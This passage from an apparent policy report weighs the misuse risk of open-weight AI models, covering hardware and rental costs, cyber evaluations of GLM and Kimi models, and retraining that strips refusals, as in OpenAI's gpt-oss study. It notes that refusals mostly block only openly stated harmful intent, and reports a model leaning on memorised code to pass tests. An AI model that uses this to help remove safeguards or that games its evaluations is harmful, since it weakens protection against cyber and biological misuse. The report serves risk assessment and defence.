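| Mid-size: GLM-5.3-Flash, 320 billion parameters at 4 bits | 160 GB | Two RTX Pro 6000 (192 GB) | $5.38 | $129 |
| GLM-5.3, smallest version | 217 GB | One B300 (288 GB) | $8.99 | $216 |
| GLM-5.3, larger 4-bit version | 467 GB | Two B300 (576 GB) | $17.98 | $432 |
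| Kimi K3 as published | 1,560 GB | Eight B300 (2,304 GB) | $71.92 | $1,726 |

Other sources give similar figures. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists the B300 at $9.50 an hour, which would bring the eight-GPU Kimi K3 set-up to $76 an hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a market reading for the B300 of $10.85 an hour on 28 November, or about $87 for eight.

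Buying a graphics card costs far more upfront than renting one. For small models, the natural choice is Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory. It launched at $1,999 and now costs at least $4,999 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. The same money would rent that card from Runpod, at $1.39 an hour, for about 3,600 hours, or 150 days of continuous use.

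Mid-size models fit on a desktop computer. Apple (2026) sells a Mac Studio with up to 512 GB of unified memory, which the main processor and the graphics processor share, so most of it can hold a model. The University of Michigan's computer store lists a version with 256 GB, enough for the smallest copy of GLM-5.3, at $11,219 (U-M Tech Shop, *Mac Studio, 2026, Apple M5 Ultra, 4TB SSD, 256GB RAM, 80-Core GPU*). Cornelißen notes that the 512 GB version could just about load the 467 GB copy and puts that machine's price at a little over €10,000, which looks too low given the price of the 256 GB version.

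In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the hardware for Llama 3.1 405B cost more than $200,000. Compressed to 4 bits, the same model would now fit on the $11,219 desktop, though it would run slowly. The minimum hardware price has therefore fallen by more than 90% in under two years, mainly because of compression and desktop computers with far more memory.

The largest models are still too expensive for most buyers to run on their own hardware. Spheron (2026) puts the price of one H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, at $25,000 to $35,000. Kimi K3 would need at least 20 of them, which would cost $500,000 to $700,000, not including the servers. Spheron rents out GPUs, so it has an interest in making ownership look expensive, but almost no private individual could afford even half that sum.

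GPU prices rose steeply during 2026. From January to the autumn, rents rose 160% for Nvidia's H200 and 35% for the older H100, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius raised its B300 price from $7.85 to $9.50 on 1 October. Prices of graphics cards for home computers rose 35% in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026). Developers should therefore date any cost estimate they give in a release document.

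### Why retraining needs more memory

Running a model only reads its weights. Training changes them, which requires storing several extra numbers for each weight. One is the gradient, which measures how changing the weight would affect the model's error on the training examples. Most methods also store two running averages based on past gradients to steady training. With the weight itself, that makes four numbers, and training usually stores them more precisely than running the model does.

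At 32 bits each, the four numbers take up 16 bytes per parameter, compared with half a byte to run the model at 4 bits. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs in 15 GB would need about 480 GB to retrain, GLM-5.3 about 12 TB and Kimi K3 about 45 TB. On top of this, the computer has to hold the intermediate results for each batch of examples until it has worked out the gradients. Engineers can reduce the memory needed by storing some of the numbers less precisely, but training still needs much more memory than running.

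Runpod rents clusters of up to 64 GPUs without a long-term contract. Sixty-four B300s together have about 18 TB of memory, which by the simple count above is enough to retrain all of GLM-5.3 but not Kimi K3. They cost $691 an hour, or about $500,000 for a month of continuous use. A team would also have to pay for its engineers, training data and failed runs.

Adapter methods avoid most of this expense by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional numbers that adjust the model's calculations. The best known is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model's weights sit in large tables, and LoRA adds a correction to a table by multiplying two much thinner ones. For example, a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers. A correction made from a 1,000-by-10 table and a 10-by-1,000 table has only 20,000 numbers to train, or 2% of the original.

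Only the adapter's weights need gradients and averages, so the frozen weights can stay compressed. If the 2% figure held throughout the 30-billion-parameter model, the frozen weights would take up 15 GB and the adapter about 10 GB during training. The total of 25 GB, not counting intermediate results, would fit on one 32 GB gaming card. For GLM-5.3, the same calculation gives about 620 GB, which would take three rented B300s at $27 an hour.

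An adapter can store less new information than full retraining can, so it is generally better at changing how a model behaves than at teaching it a large new subject. This gives some protection against people who want to add expertise the model never had, but less protection to trained refusals, because refusing is a behaviour. Adapters are small files that people can share separately from the model they modify.

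### Three ways round the hardware barrier

People who cannot afford the machines can rent them, use a model that another company hosts, or pay a company to retrain a model for them. The provider has a different amount of control in each case.

Renting a machine comes closest to owning one. Runpod promises customers full control over the software on their machine (*Rent a cloud GPU. Any model. Under 30 seconds*). A customer can load any downloaded model, including an altered copy, and no filter runs unless the customer installs one. The rental company does not normally read requests to the model or its answers, but it has the customer's account and usually a payment record, and it can shut the machine down.

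Renting can be much cheaper for customers who can tolerate interruptions. Nebius advertises B300s from $0.99 an hour on the condition that it may take the machine back at short notice. The price changes with demand, so customers can't count on it, but the arrangement suits long jobs that can stop and restart.

The second option is a third-party host, which loads the model itself and charges customers by the amount of text. Runpod sells this too, and charges $1 per million tokens for a small model from IBM. The customer needs no technical skill and can spend as little as a few cents, but the host can monitor and ban the customer if it chooses to.

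The third option is a hosted fine-tuning service, where the customer supplies training examples and the company retrains the model on its own machines. The customer needs no hardware and avoids most of the engineering. The company can inspect the examples and test the result before the customer uses it. Inspection won't catch everything. Tse and colleagues cite research in which commonly used, harmless training data accidentally weakened a model's safety training. A company that also hosts the finished model can keep monitoring how people use it, but it loses control of the model if it lets the customer download the new weights or the adapter.

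### What providers publish about checking customers

Neither of Runpod's pages describes any check on who customers are or what they intend to do. Runpod advertises that a machine is ready in under 30 seconds, with no sales call, and that people can look around without entering a credit card. Any checks before a first rental must be quick and are probably automatic. Nebius asks customers who want a discount for long-term use to sign up as a company and speak to its sales team, but its price list has no such condition for ordinary hourly rental.

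Companies do not normally put rules against misuse on their sales pages, so the absence of such rules there is weak evidence about what happens in practice. Outsiders still cannot judge from these pages how much harder rental companies make misuse. The licences for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 do not help, because neither specifies how a provider should vet individual customers.

A provider could fix this by publishing whether it verifies customers' identities, screens training data, tests retrained models, and lets customers download the new weights. This would not reveal anything useful to an attacker. Developers could then list in their release documents which hosts and fine-tuning services meet a stated standard.

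### Whether frontier misuse requires a well-resourced actor

The prices only partly support the claim by Tse and colleagues. It holds best for full retraining, where a month on a large cluster costs about half a million dollars and the team needs expertise that few people have. It also holds for anyone who wants to own the hardware for Kimi K3.

Cost is a much weaker barrier to running a model on rented machines. The lowest budget in Zhang's taxonomy of threat actors is under $1,000. At Runpod's prices, $1,000 would rent enough memory to run the smallest version of GLM-5.3 for 111 hours, or Kimi K3 for almost 14 hours. Nearly all the European terrorist plots that Zhang cites cost less than $50,000, which would keep Kimi K3 running for four weeks. Few plotters would spend their whole budget this way, but cost clearly isn't what stops them from running a model.

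Skill is a better explanation of the barrier. Setting up a model across eight GPUs is harder than using a chatbot, and retraining one is harder still, even with an adapter. Eight B300s commonly come in one server, and together they have enough memory for every model in the table. The "skilled developers" that Tse and colleagues describe, who have a single server, could therefore run the largest open-weight models and could probably retrain GLM-5.3 in a limited way. So misuse that needs the full capability of a frontier model is concentrated among people with technical skill, who may have little money.

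The claim also applies only to harms that need a frontier model, and many harms do not. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, an American policy research organisation, estimated the computing power needed for online disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. He broke real campaigns, such as automated posting around the Brexit referendum, into the text, images and audio that an attacker would have to generate. He then measured the computing power each piece needed with models of under 30 billion parameters, and varied the assumptions many times to get a range.

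A single older data-centre GPU or a high-end Apple desktop could handle most of that range. Ten of the older GPUs exceeded the highest estimate for every campaign, and Puri found ten on eBay for a total of a few thousand dollars. This shows that the attackers could produce enough material, but not that it would fool anyone. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough, but he cites experiments in which a 7-billion-parameter model was more politically persuasive than a human control group, and in which people recognised cloned voices only about 60% of the time.

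Puri also measured the computing power needed for ordinary scientific and business jobs, such as predicting protein structures and training recommendation systems. Each job needed more than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would stop these jobs first. Hardware is no longer a barrier to fraud and disinformation, and governments can't make it one again by limiting access to chips.

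### How long before frontier abilities reach consumer hardware

A developer might still rely on a model's size to keep casual misusers away for a time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on one top gaming graphics card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the analysis, the delay was six or seven months on three of Epoch's four measures and 12 months on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

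There are two reasons to think the delay is longer in practice. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, which inflates their scores. *How far behind are open models*, which compared public and private tests, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It covers open-weight models in general, not only those that fit on a gaming card, but small models are unlikely to do better.

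The sizes of current models give another way to estimate the delay. An RTX 5090 can hold a model of about 50 billion parameters at 4 bits, with 7 GB left for working memory. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so its abilities would have to fit into a model about one-fifteenth the size to run on that card. Puri examined more than 5,000 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and found that the size needed for a given score had fallen roughly tenfold in a year. At that rate, a fifteenfold reduction would take about 14 months.

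The rate may not hold, because Puri's figure comes from general tests of reasoning and knowledge, on which no model in the sample averaged more than 52%, and skill at finding and exploiting security flaws may be harder to compress. Still, Osman (2026) independently made a similar forecast in *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk to AI engineers. He expected a model as capable as GLM-5.2, which shares a base model with GLM-5.3, to run on one RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months.

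These forecasts start from an open-weight model, and Epoch AI estimated that such models were four months behind the best closed ones on average in the first part of 2026. Adding that gap to the 14 or 18 months gives a delay of about a year and a half to two years between a closed frontier model and a similar one that runs on a gaming card. *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* forecasts a longer delay for ordinary laptops. Mythos is Anthropic's most capable line of models. The essay allows a further 6 to 12 months for real-world performance to catch up with benchmark scores, but doesn't count any improvement in laptops.

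Most consumers do not own high-end consumer hardware. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* describes models that run on a personal computer as accessible to billions of people, which overstates access if the computer needs a $5,000 graphics card. Rising prices slow the spread of these models only slightly. The RTX 5090 cost a little over twice as much in 2026 as a year earlier, while the size of model needed for a given score had been falling about tenfold a year. A developer who publishes a model because few people can run it should therefore consider whether the release would still be acceptable in about two years, when many more people could. The developer should also assume that hardware prices will not stop anyone willing to rent the hardware.

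## Tests of open-weight models as released

Any forecast of when a frontier ability will reach ordinary hardware starts from the gap between closed and open-weight models. Government testers have measured that gap for cyberattacks. They ran the models without retraining them, so their results describe the models as downloaded.

### The UK comparison of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two models it thought most likely to lead open-weight models in cyber ability when they were released.

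One part of the study used 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking cryptography. AISI rates 18 of the tasks as within reach of a technical person with little security experience, 25 as apprentice level, 19 as practitioner level and 8 as expert level, meaning more than ten years of experience in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

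GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months before it. The open-weight models still matched the same closed models when AISI reran the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, so the smaller token limit in the first comparison does not explain the result.

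The other part used a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. The range, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that the full 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

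DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when new. V4-Pro's lag on the range was therefore longer than seven months, so "four to seven months" fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits V4-Pro.

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for one step or because it loses track of a long plan. This matters for open-weight models because a user with a better agent framework might fix the second problem without changing the model.

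AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Those earlier evaluations were internal, so outsiders cannot check how much of the narrowing comes from the models and how much from changes in testing. The narrowing is still plausible, because other testers have found gaps of a similar size in 2026.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests, the same 32-step range and ExploitBench.

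ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones per flaw, from reaching the faulty code to executing any code the attacker likes. The score is the share of all milestones it reaches.

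Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not reach the final milestone on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20. Its 32% therefore reflects only partial progress, which is useful to an expert who can complete the remaining steps but much less useful to anyone else.

On the range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. One of Kimi K3's ten runs completed the whole attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). So an open-weight developer had a model that could sometimes complete the range about three months after the first closed model did, but by then the best closed models succeeded in six or seven runs out of ten.

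A 10% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, since 22 independent runs would give a 90% chance of at least one success (1 - 0.9^22). But one success in ten runs is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to above 40%. Failed attempts would also have consequences on a real network. UK AISI and CAISI point out that the range has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alerts, and a route to the goal that its designers deliberately included.

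Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this offensive work. The testers could run only some of their usual evaluations because of how the model was hosted, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench and has a wide margin of error.

Tests after the weights came out fit the July results. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that in August Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to finish a whole attack scenario in tests by the security company Irregular. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Kimi K3 scored 0% on an Anthropic benchmark that requires the model to take control of a running program. Claude Mythos Preview scored only 6% on that benchmark, so Kimi K3's 0% is not very reassuring.

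### What GLM-5.2 refused and what it did not

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of how well an open-weight model's trained refusals hold up. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers with no external filter.

The testers made 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It also held up fairly well against publicly known prompts for getting past refusals, and those prompts often made its answers less detailed. The testers then gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, in which a model works through up to 300 messages to build an attack, and it never refused.

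The two results are consistent because ExploitBench tasks do not state a harmful purpose. Security researchers routinely ask for the same work, and a model that always refused it would be useless to them. Refusals that depend on stated intent will mostly stop people who say they intend harm.

The charity SaferAI got a harsher result, with GLM-5.2 refusing none of its offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Dual-use tasks also have legitimate purposes, so SaferAI's tests were probably closer to CAISI's agentic tasks than to CAISI's openly malicious requests.

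CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often, and in more detail, than American ones. The American models had their hosts' filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 ran as a self-hosting user would run it. The comparison is therefore between the products available to the public, and it does not separate the effect of refusal training from that of filtering. CAISI graded the answers for compliance and detail but did not check their accuracy. A confident wrong answer would count against a model as much as a correct one, so the result measures willingness to help but not how useful the help would be.

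CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 public attacks meant to hijack it through planted emails or documents. This resistance protects users from outsiders but does not prevent users from misusing the model themselves.

### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 was better at carrying out complete attacks than earlier open-weight models. CAISI described it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

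*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests, in which GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. Kumari reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a full working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On the harder benchmark where Kimi K3 scored nothing, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks.

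Anthropic sells a competing product, but Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government tester with no such stake, reported a similar result on 30 October. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), the institute gave each model one attempt at the 41 tasks. GLM-5.3 reached the top level on eight, Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none. On 2 October, the institute had concluded from tests of the older GLM-5.2 that open-weight models had only limited ability of this kind. Z.ai had already published GLM-5.3 by then, so the conclusion was out of date when it appeared.

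ExploitBench tests models on known flaws and gives them the patch. GLM-5.3 went further in a session where Anthropic's researchers used it to look for new flaws. It found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. Because professionals took part, the session is better evidence of what a skilled team gains than of what a beginner could do.

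The best evidence on longer attacks is Irregular's test of the released weights, described in Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular based its 13 scenarios on real incidents. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the most of any open-weight model the company had tested. Realtid reports that, in separate tests, GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all twelve. The sets of scenarios differed, but probably not enough to explain such a wide gap.

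Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model drew on code it remembered from training, sometimes for an early clue and sometimes only to confirm a finding. A model that remembers the original code can spot what the testers changed, so the score overstates its skill at finding flaws in unfamiliar software. But much of the world's software uses the same open-source code, so an attacker would also benefit from the model's memory.

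### What the tests cost

Few AI developers report what it costs to get a dangerous result, but several testers now do.

| Work | Model | Cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on the 32-step range | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | – |
| The same | GLM-5.2 | $46 | – |
| The same | Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 | $85 | – |
| All 41 ExploitBench tasks, once each | GLM-5.3 | $679 | 74 hours |
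| A working attack from two known flaws | GLM-5.3-Flash | $20.40 | 8 hours, plus 20 minutes of human attention |

The first three rows come from AISI, the fourth from 日本時事新聞 and the last from Kumari. AISI also compared costs on narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These tasks are necessarily easier, and the savings on harder ones may be smaller if the cheaper model needs more attempts.

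These figures are all estimates based on list prices for hosted access. An attacker who wants privacy has to rent machines instead. Renting hardware from Runpod for the larger 4-bit copy of GLM-5.3 would cost about $1,340 for 74 hours, roughly twice the hosted price, if the model ran as fast as the hosted service and handled one task at a time.

### Different measures of the lag

Testers have published several lags for open-weight models, and the differences come partly from what they measured.

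| Tester | Model | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber score | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Science, mathematics and software, as well as cyber | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ability | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Combined cyber index | 6 to 7 |

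The Epoch AI figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The main disagreement in the table is between this figure and CAISI's estimate of about four months for the same model.

Both organisations combine many tests into one number, and the choice of tests affects the answer. CAISI uses a method from educational testing. It assumes that each model has a single ability, θ, and each task a single difficulty, δ, and that the chance of success is

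p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI sets the scale so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it about 91% of the time. CAISI expresses an open-weight model's lag by finding the closed model with about the same ability and comparing their release dates.

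An open-weight model's lag on one cyber task is a good guide to its lag on others if models that are better at one task are also better at the rest. It is a worse guide if open-weight models catch up unevenly, which seems to be happening. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on single skills and almost seven months behind on a long attack. GLM-5.3 nearly matched the four-month-old Mythos Preview at building attacks but completed only three of Irregular's 13 scenarios. A short lag on ExploitBench therefore doesn't imply a short lag on breaking into a company.

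A lag in months also doesn't show how large the gap in ability is. In June, GLM-5.2 was level with a four-month-old closed model, but it scored 21% in CAISI's ExploitBench runs, against 57% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Closed models had improved sharply over those months, and AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would make the same jump. By the end of August, GLM-5.3 had largely done so on ExploitBench.

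### What the lag means for misusers

The lag between closed and open-weight models is roughly how long hosts can keep a dangerous ability from people they would refuse to serve. AISI calls this interval "preparation time" for defenders, who can use the closed model first.

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case so far. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders at first, and Fasano and colleagues say they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it. GLM-5.3's weights came out between four and five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Ordinary attackers had never had even monitored access to Mythos Preview, so for many of them GLM-5.3 was not a less restricted version of a service they already used.

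The published lags overstate, in one respect, how far open-weight models trail hosted ones for a misuser, because AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their hosts' filters switched off. A member of the public who asks the hosted version to build an attack meets those filters, and may get less help from it than from an open-weight model that is several months behind. Defenders can use the lag to estimate when a given ability will appear in open-weight models, but it does not measure how a misuser's best available tool compares with the frontier.

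Closed frontier models have since progressed well beyond the 32-step range. On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences and no planted route to the goal, in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The median cost of a solution was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

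AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. AISI has not published a Zero Energy result for any open-weight model. If a lag of four to seven months also held for this kind of attack, an open-weight model would solve the range by about mid-2027. It might take longer, given how far GLM-5.3 trails on multi-stage attacks.

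### Whether the host changes the result

The same weights can behave differently on different services, because hosts add their own filters, compress models to different degrees and choose different settings. CAISI warns that its results, especially on safeguards, might differ from those of tests run through Z.ai's service or another host. It tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, apparently the one Z.ai serves, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that compression had not reduced the model's performance.

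No study has yet isolated how the host affects a model's behaviour. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, found large differences in behaviour between Moonshot's service and a third-party host, but the model's reasoning mode was turned off only on the third-party host, so the audit does not show that the host caused the differences. A test of the host's effect would run the same weights on several services, with the same reasoning mode and other settings.

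### Why these scores are lower bounds

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tailor its elicitation to them. The Japanese test shows how large such an underestimate can be.

When Japan's AI Safety Institute first ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the model scored 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The researchers found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. They then changed how the test software handled the model's own earlier reasoning. GLM-5.3's submissions rose from 19 to 181 and its score rose to 8.34, with no change to the weights. GLM-5.2's score also rose, but only to 3.37. The table gives the ExploitBench results as percentages of the maximum score.

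| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| Japan's institute, original set-up | 17.5 | 3.8 |
| Japan's institute, corrected set-up | 21.0 | 52.1 |
| CAISI | 21.4 | About 61 |
| AISI and CAISI together | 24 | – |

The researchers noticed the problem because a new model had done worse than the old one. If the fault had lowered GLM-5.3's score by only a third, the result would have looked reasonable, and they might have published it. Some of the remaining differences in the table have simple causes. 日本時事新聞 notes that CAISI gave GLM-5.3 three attempts at each task and kept the best, while the Japanese institute allowed one. An attacker would also keep the best attempt.

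Smaller choices also affect scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had recommended. Outside testers might not have found this prompt on their own, and developers may not publish the best prompt for every kind of task, least of all for attacks. Tests can underestimate closed models in the same way, so better elicitation would not necessarily shorten the measured lag between open and closed models.

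CAISI also left the trained refusals in place. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because the tests measure only what prompting can achieve.

The scores are lower bounds on what the models could do in the same tests, but they can overstate the danger to real targets. The Japanese institute ran V8 without the rest of the browser, whose other protections would limit the damage from many successful attacks. The flaws were already public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included analyses of them, or even working attacks.

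## Experiments that retrain a model to measure its worst case

Better prompts and test software can only draw out abilities the published weights already have. Someone who downloads a model can also change its weights, and the developer's test results then no longer describe the model that person is using.

The released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused to answer a set of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, so it scored about 0%. OpenAI then retrained a copy, which scored above 20%, OpenAI's rough estimate of a human expert's score. Much of the necessary knowledge was probably already in the released weights, and the 0% score measured only how often the model answered.

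Testing the released version may be least informative for the largest models. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size. The UK AI Security Institute considers control of the training data and audits with full access to the weights the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk. It favors full access because auditors who can only send questions and read answers cannot examine modified versions.

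In a retraining study, the developer's staff or outside testers act as the attacker. They retrain a copy of the model, run the same tests on the copy and the original, and compare both with other models. The result seems to be a lower bound on what an attacker could get from the weights, because it shows what one team achieved with the methods of its day, and another team may do better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) treat even the strongest attacks they could devise as a lower bound, while Tse and colleagues describe the result of a retraining study as an upper bound.

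### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss. The researchers retrained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, also tracks whether models can improve AI systems, but the researchers left this out because they thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area.

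Under the policy, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below High, so the researchers compared gpt-oss with o3. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 that did not refuse. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

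Further training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without much loss of general ability. The table compares the versions specialised in biology or cybersecurity with other models.

| Test | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical, unwritten biology knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
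| Long questions on biological threats | Worse | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols from experts' own laboratory work | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About level on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | No comparison |
| Simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | No comparison |

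The first row differs slightly from Zhang's account, in which gpt-oss scored 1.2 points below OpenAI's best closed model on the same kind of question. Wallace and colleagues compared a near-final version of gpt-oss with o3, so the version or the comparison model may explain the difference. Both gaps are too small to matter.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the model's refusals and giving it web access. The retrained model still fell short of human experts at debugging laboratory protocols, although some of the training targeted that skill. This is somewhat reassuring about misuse by novices, who are likely to need help when an experiment goes wrong.

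In cybersecurity, retraining raised scores on the professional-level hacking challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. Removing refusals did not help because the original model had never refused these tests. It failed mainly because it managed its time poorly, used tools clumsily and gave up too early. Other ways of drawing out its ability raised scores by no more than four percentage points.

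Repeated attempts would help an attacker more. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded group could make that many attempts while searching a copy of some software for flaws, but an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

OpenAI's small gain in cybersecurity may not be typical of later models. Z.ai more than doubled GLM's ExploitBench score in 2026 through further training on the same base model. OpenAI's gain may have been small because the training material available in 2025 included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

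### How firmly OpenAI stated its conclusion

Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss may slightly increase the biological risk from open models but does not advance the frontier by much. They say their results contributed to the decision to release the model. They also say that the measurements are noisy and that they did not aim to settle the model's overall risk level.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a firmer conclusion. It reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model "did not reach High capability" in either area, even after robust retraining. The card's introduction also states that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. The card does not mention the possible small addition, so someone who reads only the card will be more confident than the researchers were.

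The claim that the retrained model was weaker than o3 holds for OpenAI's own tests taken together, but the two models were about level on SecureBio's. OpenAI judged o3 to be below High, so SecureBio's result does not overturn the conclusion, but it leaves less room for error.

The study did not compare gpt-oss with other open-weight models on cybersecurity, so it cannot show how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download. OpenAI's main reason for not worrying was that the scores were low in absolute terms.

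The biology comparisons probably exaggerate what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI retrained its own model but not the three open-weight competitors. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the competitors' worst-case capabilities. But the study may also understate what gpt-oss added, because the specialist training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the researchers did not try to restore the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out earlier.

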